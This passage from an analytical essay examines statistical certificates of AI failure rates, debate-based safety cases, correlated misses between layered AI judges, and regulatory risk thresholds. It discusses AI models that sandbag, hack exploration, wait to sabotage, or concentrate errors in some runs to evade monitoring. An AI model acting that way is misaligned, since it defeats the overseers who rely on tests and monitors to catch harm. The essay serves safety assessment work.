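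A certificate could extend this evidence to other tasks of the same kind, for example by showing that the model succeeds in at most 1% of attempts. But the model might solve one task in a hundred every time, and an attacker would only have to find such a task. Or it might have a 1% chance on every attempt, in which case an attacker who can check the results and tries 500 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker may also give the model better tools or train it further, and the certificate does not cover the altered system.

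Barrett and colleagues prompted 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini to act as experts from different fields and estimate how likely various objections to the template were to hold up. The panel gave a 68% probability to the objection that aggregate scores miss real capabilities. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but this consistency is little reason to trust the figure, because copies of one model probably make the same mistakes.

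A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a risk report that relies partly on a model's limited skill at long software tasks, Anthropic considers whether sandbagging could have distorted the assessment.

Claims about a model's aims are even further from what a certificate measures. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that there was no significant risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. An observed rate of misbehavior does not settle such a claim either way. In another risk report, Anthropic says it saw a model willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks, but did not believe this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. Conversely, a model with harmful aims could have a perfect record if it waits until sabotage would succeed.

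METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence against frequent sabotage, but they do little to rule out a model that waits before attempting it.

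### A safety argument based on debate

The fullest use of an error bound in a safety argument comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, does work that would take people one to two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

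People may be unable to grade such work directly, so the company trains the agent by debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, narrowing the dispute step by step, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides the last point. The safety case makes four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
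2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit ε, because training continues.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this deployment.

The bound ε′ would come from a theoretical argument about the game. A held-out test could not establish it, because nobody has correct answers to many of the agent's questions. A certificate could still support a narrower claim. Buhl and colleagues require evidence that the model imitating the human judges has limited systematic error. The company could randomly sample disputes, collect human verdicts on them, and bound how often the model disagrees with those verdicts. The disputes would have to come from fully trained debaters, since a debater can win by steering the debate toward points that the model gets wrong.

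Other parts of the argument still lack evidence. The first claim fails if the system engages in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out, and say that their sketch cannot yet be used to make a strong argument for alignment.

### Retraining in a low-stakes setting

To keep the error rate below ε, the company uses debate to evaluate everything the agent does in deployment and retrains it after every k actions. If the questions change, or if the agent only pretended to be honest during training, retraining should correct the agent's behavior. But this works only if the agent can do little damage before it is retrained.

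Buhl and colleagues therefore require a low-stakes setting, as Paul Christiano defined it. If ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, then ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. Over T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most on the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term comes from the delay before retraining and grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its share of the loss per decision shrinks over time. The second term comes from errors that debate fails to catch, and retraining does not remove it. Ignoring constant factors, with a million decisions, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.1%, the delay can add as much loss as 100,000 worst-case decisions, and the uncaught errors as much as 1,000. Retraining after every decision would lower the first figure to 1,000 too.

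### Expected errors and the number needed for harm

The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Nobody can tell where debate fails to catch errors, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, which covers errors that a model places strategically. The company must then show that the agent cannot make Z errors in one run. Buhl and colleagues call this step straightforward and propose to calculate the expected number of bad actions from the error rate and the number of actions.

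For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions in a run and errs on 0.1% of them makes 10 errors on average. Suppose that serious sabotage takes 50. If errors are independent, the probability of 50 or more in one run is below one in 10^18. But an agent that makes 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others also averages 10. In general, Markov's inequality gives

Pr[ at least Z errors in a run ] ≤ nε / Z,

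where n is the number of actions. In this example, the right side is 20%. An expected count well below Z is therefore not enough if the agent can concentrate its errors in certain runs.

To limit the probability of 50 or more errors in a run to 1% without assuming independence, the company has to show that the error rate is at most 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 error-free tests. It could instead check whole runs. That would take 299 runs with fewer than 50 errors each, or about three million labels if experts have to check every action.

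The value of Z can also change. Continued training may teach the agent actions that are each more harmful, so it needs fewer of them. If the agent can coordinate across runs despite the resets, errors from different runs can add up. Subtly misleading statements that debate does not count as errors could also accumulate over a long period.

In a high-stakes setting, Z may be 1, meaning that a single error can cause an unacceptable outcome. If every error is that severe, an agent with an independent 0.1% chance of error on each of 10,000 actions has a 99.995% chance of causing such an outcome in a single run. Lowering that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about one in a million, and the company would still have to convert the risk per run into a yearly risk. The third key claim also fails, because retraining after the first error comes too late. The company would have to rule out in advance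 that the agent behaves differently in deployment.

For such settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the company could apply debate to many candidate actions before the agent takes one, which would reduce the error rate further. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when judging severe errors, so that the remaining errors are mostly harmless. A safety case would need evidence to rely on this, because it contradicts the worst-case assumption that the fourth claim depends on.

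### Combining safeguards

When one safeguard misses too much, a developer can add another. As with the voting programs that Butler and Finelli examined, the benefit depends on how often both fail on the same input. For two safeguards that see the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + c · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ),

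where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and c is the correlation between the misses. For two judges that each miss 1%:

| Correlation | Harmful actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.56 | 0.56% |
| 1 | 1% |

The value 0.56 comes from an experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which AI judges chose the better of two answers when the right choice was known. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the same correlation held for judges that each miss 1% of harmful actions, they would miss the same action 56 times as often as independent judges. The correlation may differ between the two tasks.

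Using a second judge from another company may not help much. In the same experiment, frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find higher correlations between models that shared a developer or base architecture, but it also found higher correlations between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

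Pairing a judge with a weaker model can leave fewer shared errors than pairing it with an equally accurate one. Frontier models and small open models had an average error correlation of only 0.07 in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. By the formula, a judge that errs 8% of the time and one that errs 34% of the time would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two 8% judges with a correlation of 0.56. But the weaker judge would cause more false alarms, because a system that blocks an action whenever either judge flags it would block every harmless action that the weaker judge flags.

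Agreement between judges is not evidence that they err independently. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that error bounds based on agreement break down when models share errors, because models that consistently make the same mistake do not contradict each other on it. Testing each judge separately does not establish independence either. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, security researchers recommend layered safeguards without having measured whether any pair fails on different inputs. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, estimates based on single safeguards understated how often the combined system failed in every comparison precise enough to be conclusive.

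The company should therefore run both judges on the same representative harmful actions and count how many both miss. If they both miss none of 1,000 actions, the pair misses at most 0.3% of such actions, whether or not the judges err independently. Without this test, the safety case can cite only the better judge's bound.

Studying why judges fail together also helps. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson on programs that different people wrote to the same specification. Later analysis traced most of the coinciding failures to a few kinds of fault. If two judges share such a weakness, the company can test for it directly.

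*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures what share of the improvement expected under independence a combination achieves. For two equally reliable judges, this share is 1 − c, where c is the correlation between their errors. A high share can be misleading. With a correlation of 0.1, the second judge provides 90% of the expected improvement, but the joint miss rate is eleven times what it would be under independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends remeasuring the correlation whenever a model changes.

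### Confidence in the whole argument

Even a valid certificate is only one part of a safety case, and the reviewer has to judge the whole case. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method described by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to the cyberattack template. The developer first shows that the argument is logically sound and the evidence is strong. Then the developer and outside challengers look for defeaters, reasons the argument might fail, and try to answer them. Finally, the developer decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

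The method also offers ways to calculate confidence. One is to add up the doubts about all the components, which applies the union bound to an argument. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment with seven components and found that 95% confidence in its conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. Multiplying the components' probabilities instead, which assumes they are independent, gives almost the same result.

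By that standard, a certificate with 95% confidence would use up all of the permitted 5% doubt. For bounding the failure rate at 1%, raising the confidence to 99.3% takes only about 490 error-free tests instead of 299. But more tests do not make it more likely that the sample is representative or the labels are correct, and these are probably the larger doubts. A confidence level is also not a degree of belief in a particular bound, which a reviewer may have other reasons to trust or distrust.

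Many safety engineers are skeptical of such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using the totals mainly to compare versions of an argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that they do not think a single measurement can express confidence in a case.

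Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most existing safety-case sketches for frontier AI treat a system as safe because its developer found no problems when testing it for deployment. In aerospace, by contrast, systems are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing is only one step. They want developers to start by identifying hazards, collect evidence at every stage of a system's life, and name a person responsible for accepting the remaining risk. They also criticize the cyberattack template for supporting one claim directly with evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough.

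Certificates are open to the same criticism. They are test evidence about a finished model, and a developer with a precise figure may be tempted to leave out the argument. A bound on the judge's error rate doesn't show which hazards the developer considered or what it did to reduce them. The criticism applies less to the debate-based sketch, whose evidence concerns how the developer trains the agent before and during deployment.

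### Recording doubt about a certificate

The confidence level accounts only for an unlucky sample, so a reviewer should record doubts about the certificate's assumptions separately. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats a possibly wrong assumption as a defeater, and *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a finished case to list the defeaters it has answered. Barrett and colleagues distinguish defeaters by whether they challenge the claim, the evidence, or the inference from one to the other. For the coding agent's judge, the record might look like this:

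| Defeater | What it challenges | What could answer it | If nobody can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent audit found an error rate of 4% | The claim | Proof of a mistake in the audit | Withdraw the claim |
| Engineers may have trained the judge on test actions | The evidence | Access logs, or a new sealed test | Disregard the certificate |
| Experts may have mislabelled some actions | The evidence | A second, more careful labelling of a random sample | Add the highest plausible share of wrong labels to the bound |
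| The agent has received new tools since the test | The inference | Labels for actions that use the new tools | Limit the claim to the old tools |
| The agent may recognize tests | The inference | Random audits of live actions | Limit the claim to behavior in tests |

Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. If a reviewer suspects that test data leaked into training, raising the bound from 1% to 2% is therefore not enough, because if the data did leak, the true error rate could be far higher and the test can't show whether it is. Adjusting the bound makes sense only when the reviewer can put an upper limit on the size of the problem. For example, if at most 0.5% of the labels are wrong, a bound of 1% becomes 1.5%.

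Minor doubts can remain in the safety case if the person responsible explicitly accepts them. Barrett and colleagues propose a separate category for doubts about an environment the developer doesn't control. Future changes in what users ask for would belong there, recorded with a review date and a list of events that trigger an earlier review. Some of these doubts concern dangers that nobody has foreseen, so nobody can estimate the risk of accepting them. For these, Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more and arguing that it will be sufficient.

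## Can a certificate show that a model meets a risk threshold?

A certificate can show that a model meets a threshold only if the threshold is a failure rate on stated inputs. Current thresholds rarely have that form, and most describe what a model can do without limiting how likely harm may be. A limit on yearly harm would be more informative, but the failure rate is only one of five numbers needed to calculate yearly harm. No realistic amount of testing could show that a model meets a limit as strict as aviation's one failure in a billion hours, and aviation engineers don't rely on testing alone to meet it.

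### What current thresholds measure

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. Providers who sign the code commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to develop, release or use a model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that providers must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what the model can do, but may choose how much risk to accept. Fixing the criteria early stops a provider from loosening them just before a release, but it does not give auditors a common failure rate to test for.

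OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts severe harm at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These figures set how large a harm must be to count, not how probable it may be. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its rules for accepting the remaining risk set no maximum probability and rely on a "holistic judgment" instead. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which the framework does not define with a number either. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

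Other developers also define their thresholds by capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists nine companies that do so. Of these, xAI and Magic rely most on benchmark scores. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another set of capability levels to track.

| Rule | What crosses the threshold | What a failure-rate bound could add |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10^25 operations | Nothing, since the developer can add up the operations |
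| OpenAI, weapons (Tier 2) | Meaningful help for people with basic training in creating known biological or chemical threats | A success rate on sampled tasks |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks (Tier 3) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | A success rate on sampled targets |
| Anthropic, automated research | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Nothing |

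Even where a bound could add something, it is poorly suited to a capability threshold. A company can show that a model has crossed the threshold by getting it to perform the dangerous task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports such a finding from September 2026, when Astra became the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Showing that a model is still below the threshold means showing that it can't perform the task, and a certificate is weak evidence of that. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may reveal more.

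### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

A risk threshold can be very different from a failure rate, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold on November 10, 2026, in an amendment to the filing for its stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

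Both statements can be true because the policy allows two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic may either "observe or expect". If a normal year's improvement in AI capabilities equals the gain from a ninefold increase in effective computing power, a year at double the pace would equal the gain from an 81-fold increase. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the change.

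The pace of a company's research has no failure rate, because it has no distribution of inputs and no rule for which outputs count as failures. Anthropic could have crossed the threshold even if every model in the series had a certified failure rate of one in a million. The evidence is a trend, a judgment about its causes and a forecast. Outsiders cannot fully check it, because Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts from what METR could publish.

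Past progress is easier to measure, but researchers can still disagree about it. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

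### From a failure rate to harm per year

Suppose instead that a regulator set a limit on expected harm per year. For the coding agent and its judge, the calculation would be

expected yearly loss = N · h · m · c · L.

As before, h is the share of actions that are harmful and m is the judge's miss rate. N is the number of actions per year, c is the chance that a missed harmful action causes damage, and L is the average loss when it does. With the illustrative values below, the agent attempts 12,000 harmful actions a year. The judge misses 120 of them, 12 of those cause damage, and the expected annual loss is $600,000.

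| Quantity | Example | Can a certificate bound it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions, N | 12 million a year | No. Next year's use is a forecast |
| Share that are harmful, h | 0.1% | Yes, for the period that a random audit covers |
| Share that the judge misses, m | 1% | Yes, with representative harmful actions |
| Chance that a miss causes damage, c | 10% | Only with a random sample of misses whose effects someone has traced |
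| Average loss, L | $50,000 | Only if the largest possible loss is known, and then often loosely |

The average loss is hard to bound because rare disasters can dominate it. Suppose one incident could cost up to $1 billion. Even if 1,000 randomly sampled incidents had all cost almost nothing, under the rule of three, up to three in 1,000 could still cost $1 billion. The bound would then be about $3 million on the average loss and $36 million on the yearly loss, instead of $600,000 a year.

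Each number must also apply to the actions that remain after the previous step. The company cannot estimate c from the harmful actions that the judge caught, because that estimate will be too low if subtle sabotage is both the hardest to catch and the most damaging.

A regulator can also use the formula to work back from a limit on incidents to the miss rate it requires. With these values, a limit of one damaging incident a year requires a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,200. Certifying that rate takes about 3,600 tests on representative harmful actions, with no misses. If customers use the agent ten times as much the following year, the required miss rate falls to 1 in 12,000, and the company needs ten times as many tests for the same judge. A fixed limit on failures per use would let the total harm grow tenfold.

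For the harms in OpenAI's definition, the judge's miss rate may matter less than the rest of the calculation. Suppose the company wants the chance of a billion-dollar incident to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the judge misses 120 harmful actions a year, meeting that target requires fewer than one in 1.2 million misses to lead to such an incident. To estimate that rate, the company has to study which systems the agent can reach and what would stop the damage from spreading, because testing the judge doesn't measure either.

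### Confidence and very small rates

A limit of one in a million is harder to support than the certified rate suggests, because the certificate itself may be false. Let B be the certified failure rate and δ the probability that the method produces a false bound. Then

Pr[ certificate issued and next input fails ] ≤ B + δ.

If the bound is true, the model fails on the next input with probability at most B. The bound is false with probability at most δ, and in that case the failure probability could be as high as 1. The overall probability of failure on the next input is therefore only guaranteed to be at most B + δ. With a certified rate of one in a million and 95% confidence, B + δ is 5.0001%, so the certified rate and confidence level alone cannot support a claim that this probability is at most one in a million.

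Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million takes 3.0 million tests without a failure at 95% confidence and 13.8 million at 99.9999%. At the higher level, the sum of the certified failure rate and the bound's error probability falls to two in a million.

For a clean held-out test, the sum is also too pessimistic, because a judge that fails often would almost never pass the test. The probability that a judge with failure rate p passes n tests and then fails on the next input is p(1 − p)^n. For three million tests, this is at most about one in eight million, whatever p is. A reviewer who knows how the company ran the test can use this stronger result.

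All these calculations take the certificate's assumptions for granted. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined what happens to a very small risk estimate when the argument behind it may be flawed. The total probability of harm is

Pr[harm] = Pr[harm | sound] · Pr[sound] + Pr[harm | flawed] · Pr[flawed].

When the estimate is much smaller than the probability of a flaw, the second term can dominate. One example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. More precise calculations with the same model would not have corrected the error.

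Suppose a company has certified a failure rate of one in a million but thinks there is a 1% chance that its assumptions are wrong. If they are wrong, it thinks the judge fails once in a thousand. Its overall estimate is then about 11 failures per million, about 10 of which come from the chance that the assumptions are wrong. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would only lower the estimate to about 10. Evidence of a different kind, such as a second team's labels or an audit of live actions, could reduce the company's doubt about its assumptions.

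### A regulator's number and a statistical test

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a threshold that a statistical test could check. They argue that the EU AI Act, the American NIST risk framework and other major rules require systems to have acceptable risk without defining it as a number. Their procedure has two stages:

1. A regulator publicly fixes an acceptable failure rate and an input domain, meaning the variations in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise that the system must handle.
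2. The developer or an outside assessor tests the system. It receives a certificate only if an upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit.

Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. The choice is a value judgment, so they want the public to debate it before engineers test anything. The input domain matters as much as the rate. They cite a study in which small changes in wording or format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A material update to the system or a change in where it is used requires a new certificate.

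The second stage adapts two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts from one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the normal curve to calculate how often a disturbance would raise the confidence in a wrong answer above a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

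RoMA relies on the normality assumption to estimate rare failures from few tests. Suppose that 1,000 disturbed copies of an image produce wrong-answer scores with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a score above 0.5 is a failure. A score of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, so under a normal distribution about one score in a billion would be higher. But if one disturbance in 100,000 makes the network fail for some unrelated reason, there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 copies contains such a disturbance. The scores could then pass the normality test even though the true failure rate was about 10,000 times the calculated one.

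Levy and Perl's comparisons of RoMA with exact calculations are encouraging for common failures. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values. For a language model given text with random typing errors, it estimated the share of harmless disturbances at 94.44% and 93.94% in two cases, where the exact figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. In the second case it understated the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is a million times as large as a risk threshold of one in a billion.

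When language models are tested on inputs with typing errors, their scores often fail the normality test. Levy and Perl accept that RoMA then provides no formal guarantee, even if its estimate is close. They suggest either counting exactly, which is feasible only in small domains, or changing the input domain, for instance from typing errors to words with similar meanings. A certificate for the new domain may be valid, but it would not cover the typing errors that users will still make.

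The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks, because RoMA treats disturbances as random accidents. It does not cover inputs outside the agreed domain either, and for these Levy and Perl propose a separate monitor that switches the system to a safe fallback. Finally, gRoMA only tests disturbances of inputs that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian whom the network misses in the original photograph does not count as a failure.

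Levy and Perl's worked example is a car's automatic emergency braking system. The regulator sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours and divides it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. The developer then runs gRoMA on images of pedestrians. Levy and Perl describe what would follow from a pass or a fail, but they tested no braking network and report no failure rate. They call the example a proof of concept and leave a test on a real system to future work.

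They mention that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they do not give the result. It is

n = ln(100) / (2 · (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18,

even if the estimated failure rate is zero. At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The images would also have to be independently drawn originals, not copies of a few photographs. With the binomial bound, the developer would need about 4.6 billion independent tests without a failure. That is 500 million times fewer, but still far more than anyone is likely to collect and label.

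The units don't match either, because the limit is per hour and the test measures failures per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a failure on any one image could cause a missed stop, the failure rate per image would have to be at most about one in 100 trillion to meet the limit.

The first stage of the proposal does not depend on these tools. A regulator could require that a judge miss at most 1% of a defined class of harmful commands, and could have an auditor draw a sealed sample. If the judge caught all of 299 random commands from that class, it would meet the requirement at 95% confidence, without assuming a normal distribution. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has started the public process needed to choose such a number.

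### How aviation supports one in a billion

Under the ARP 4754 guideline, aircraft engineers assign each function of an aircraft an acceptable failure probability based on how critical it is. For flight control, this is one in a billion per hour, the number that Levy and Perl borrow. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have about one such failure every 20 years on average.

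Butler and Finelli's argument that testing cannot confirm such a rate applies here too. Engineers instead calculate the whole function's failure rate from those of its parts. They can measure how a hydraulic pump wears out using data from thousands of similar pumps. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Most of the work goes into showing that the channels are independent, for example by giving them separate power supplies and routing their cables through different parts of the aircraft.

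Software does not wear out, and identical copies share the same mistakes, so engineers do not give it a measured failure rate. Instead, they follow a development standard called DO-178. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, with the most thorough checks for the most critical software. Levy and Perl cite a 2011 paper that found no commercial crash caused by a failure of software certified this way. That record supports the development process as a whole, but it does not show that any particular program fails less than once in a billion hours.

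An AI developer cannot simply adopt DO-178, because a network's weights are learned from data, not written to meet a requirement. Exact verification has worked for small collision-avoidance networks, but Levy and Perl put its practical limit at a few thousand neurons. European standards bodies have a working group on certifying neural networks for aircraft.

Setting the target for the whole system carries over more easily. Suppose the coding-agent company wants attempts to delete the customer database to cause permanent loss at most once in a million. Showing this by testing the judge alone would take about three million representative attempts without a miss. The company could instead certify that the judge misses at most 1% of attempts, which takes 299 tests, and that restoring the database from a backup fails at most once in 10,000 times, which takes about 30,000 automated tests. If the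 two failures are independent, the combined rate is at most one in a million, with 90% confidence that both bounds are true. To support the assumption of independence, engineers would have to check that the agent cannot access the backups. If it can, a single undetected command could delete both the database and its backup.
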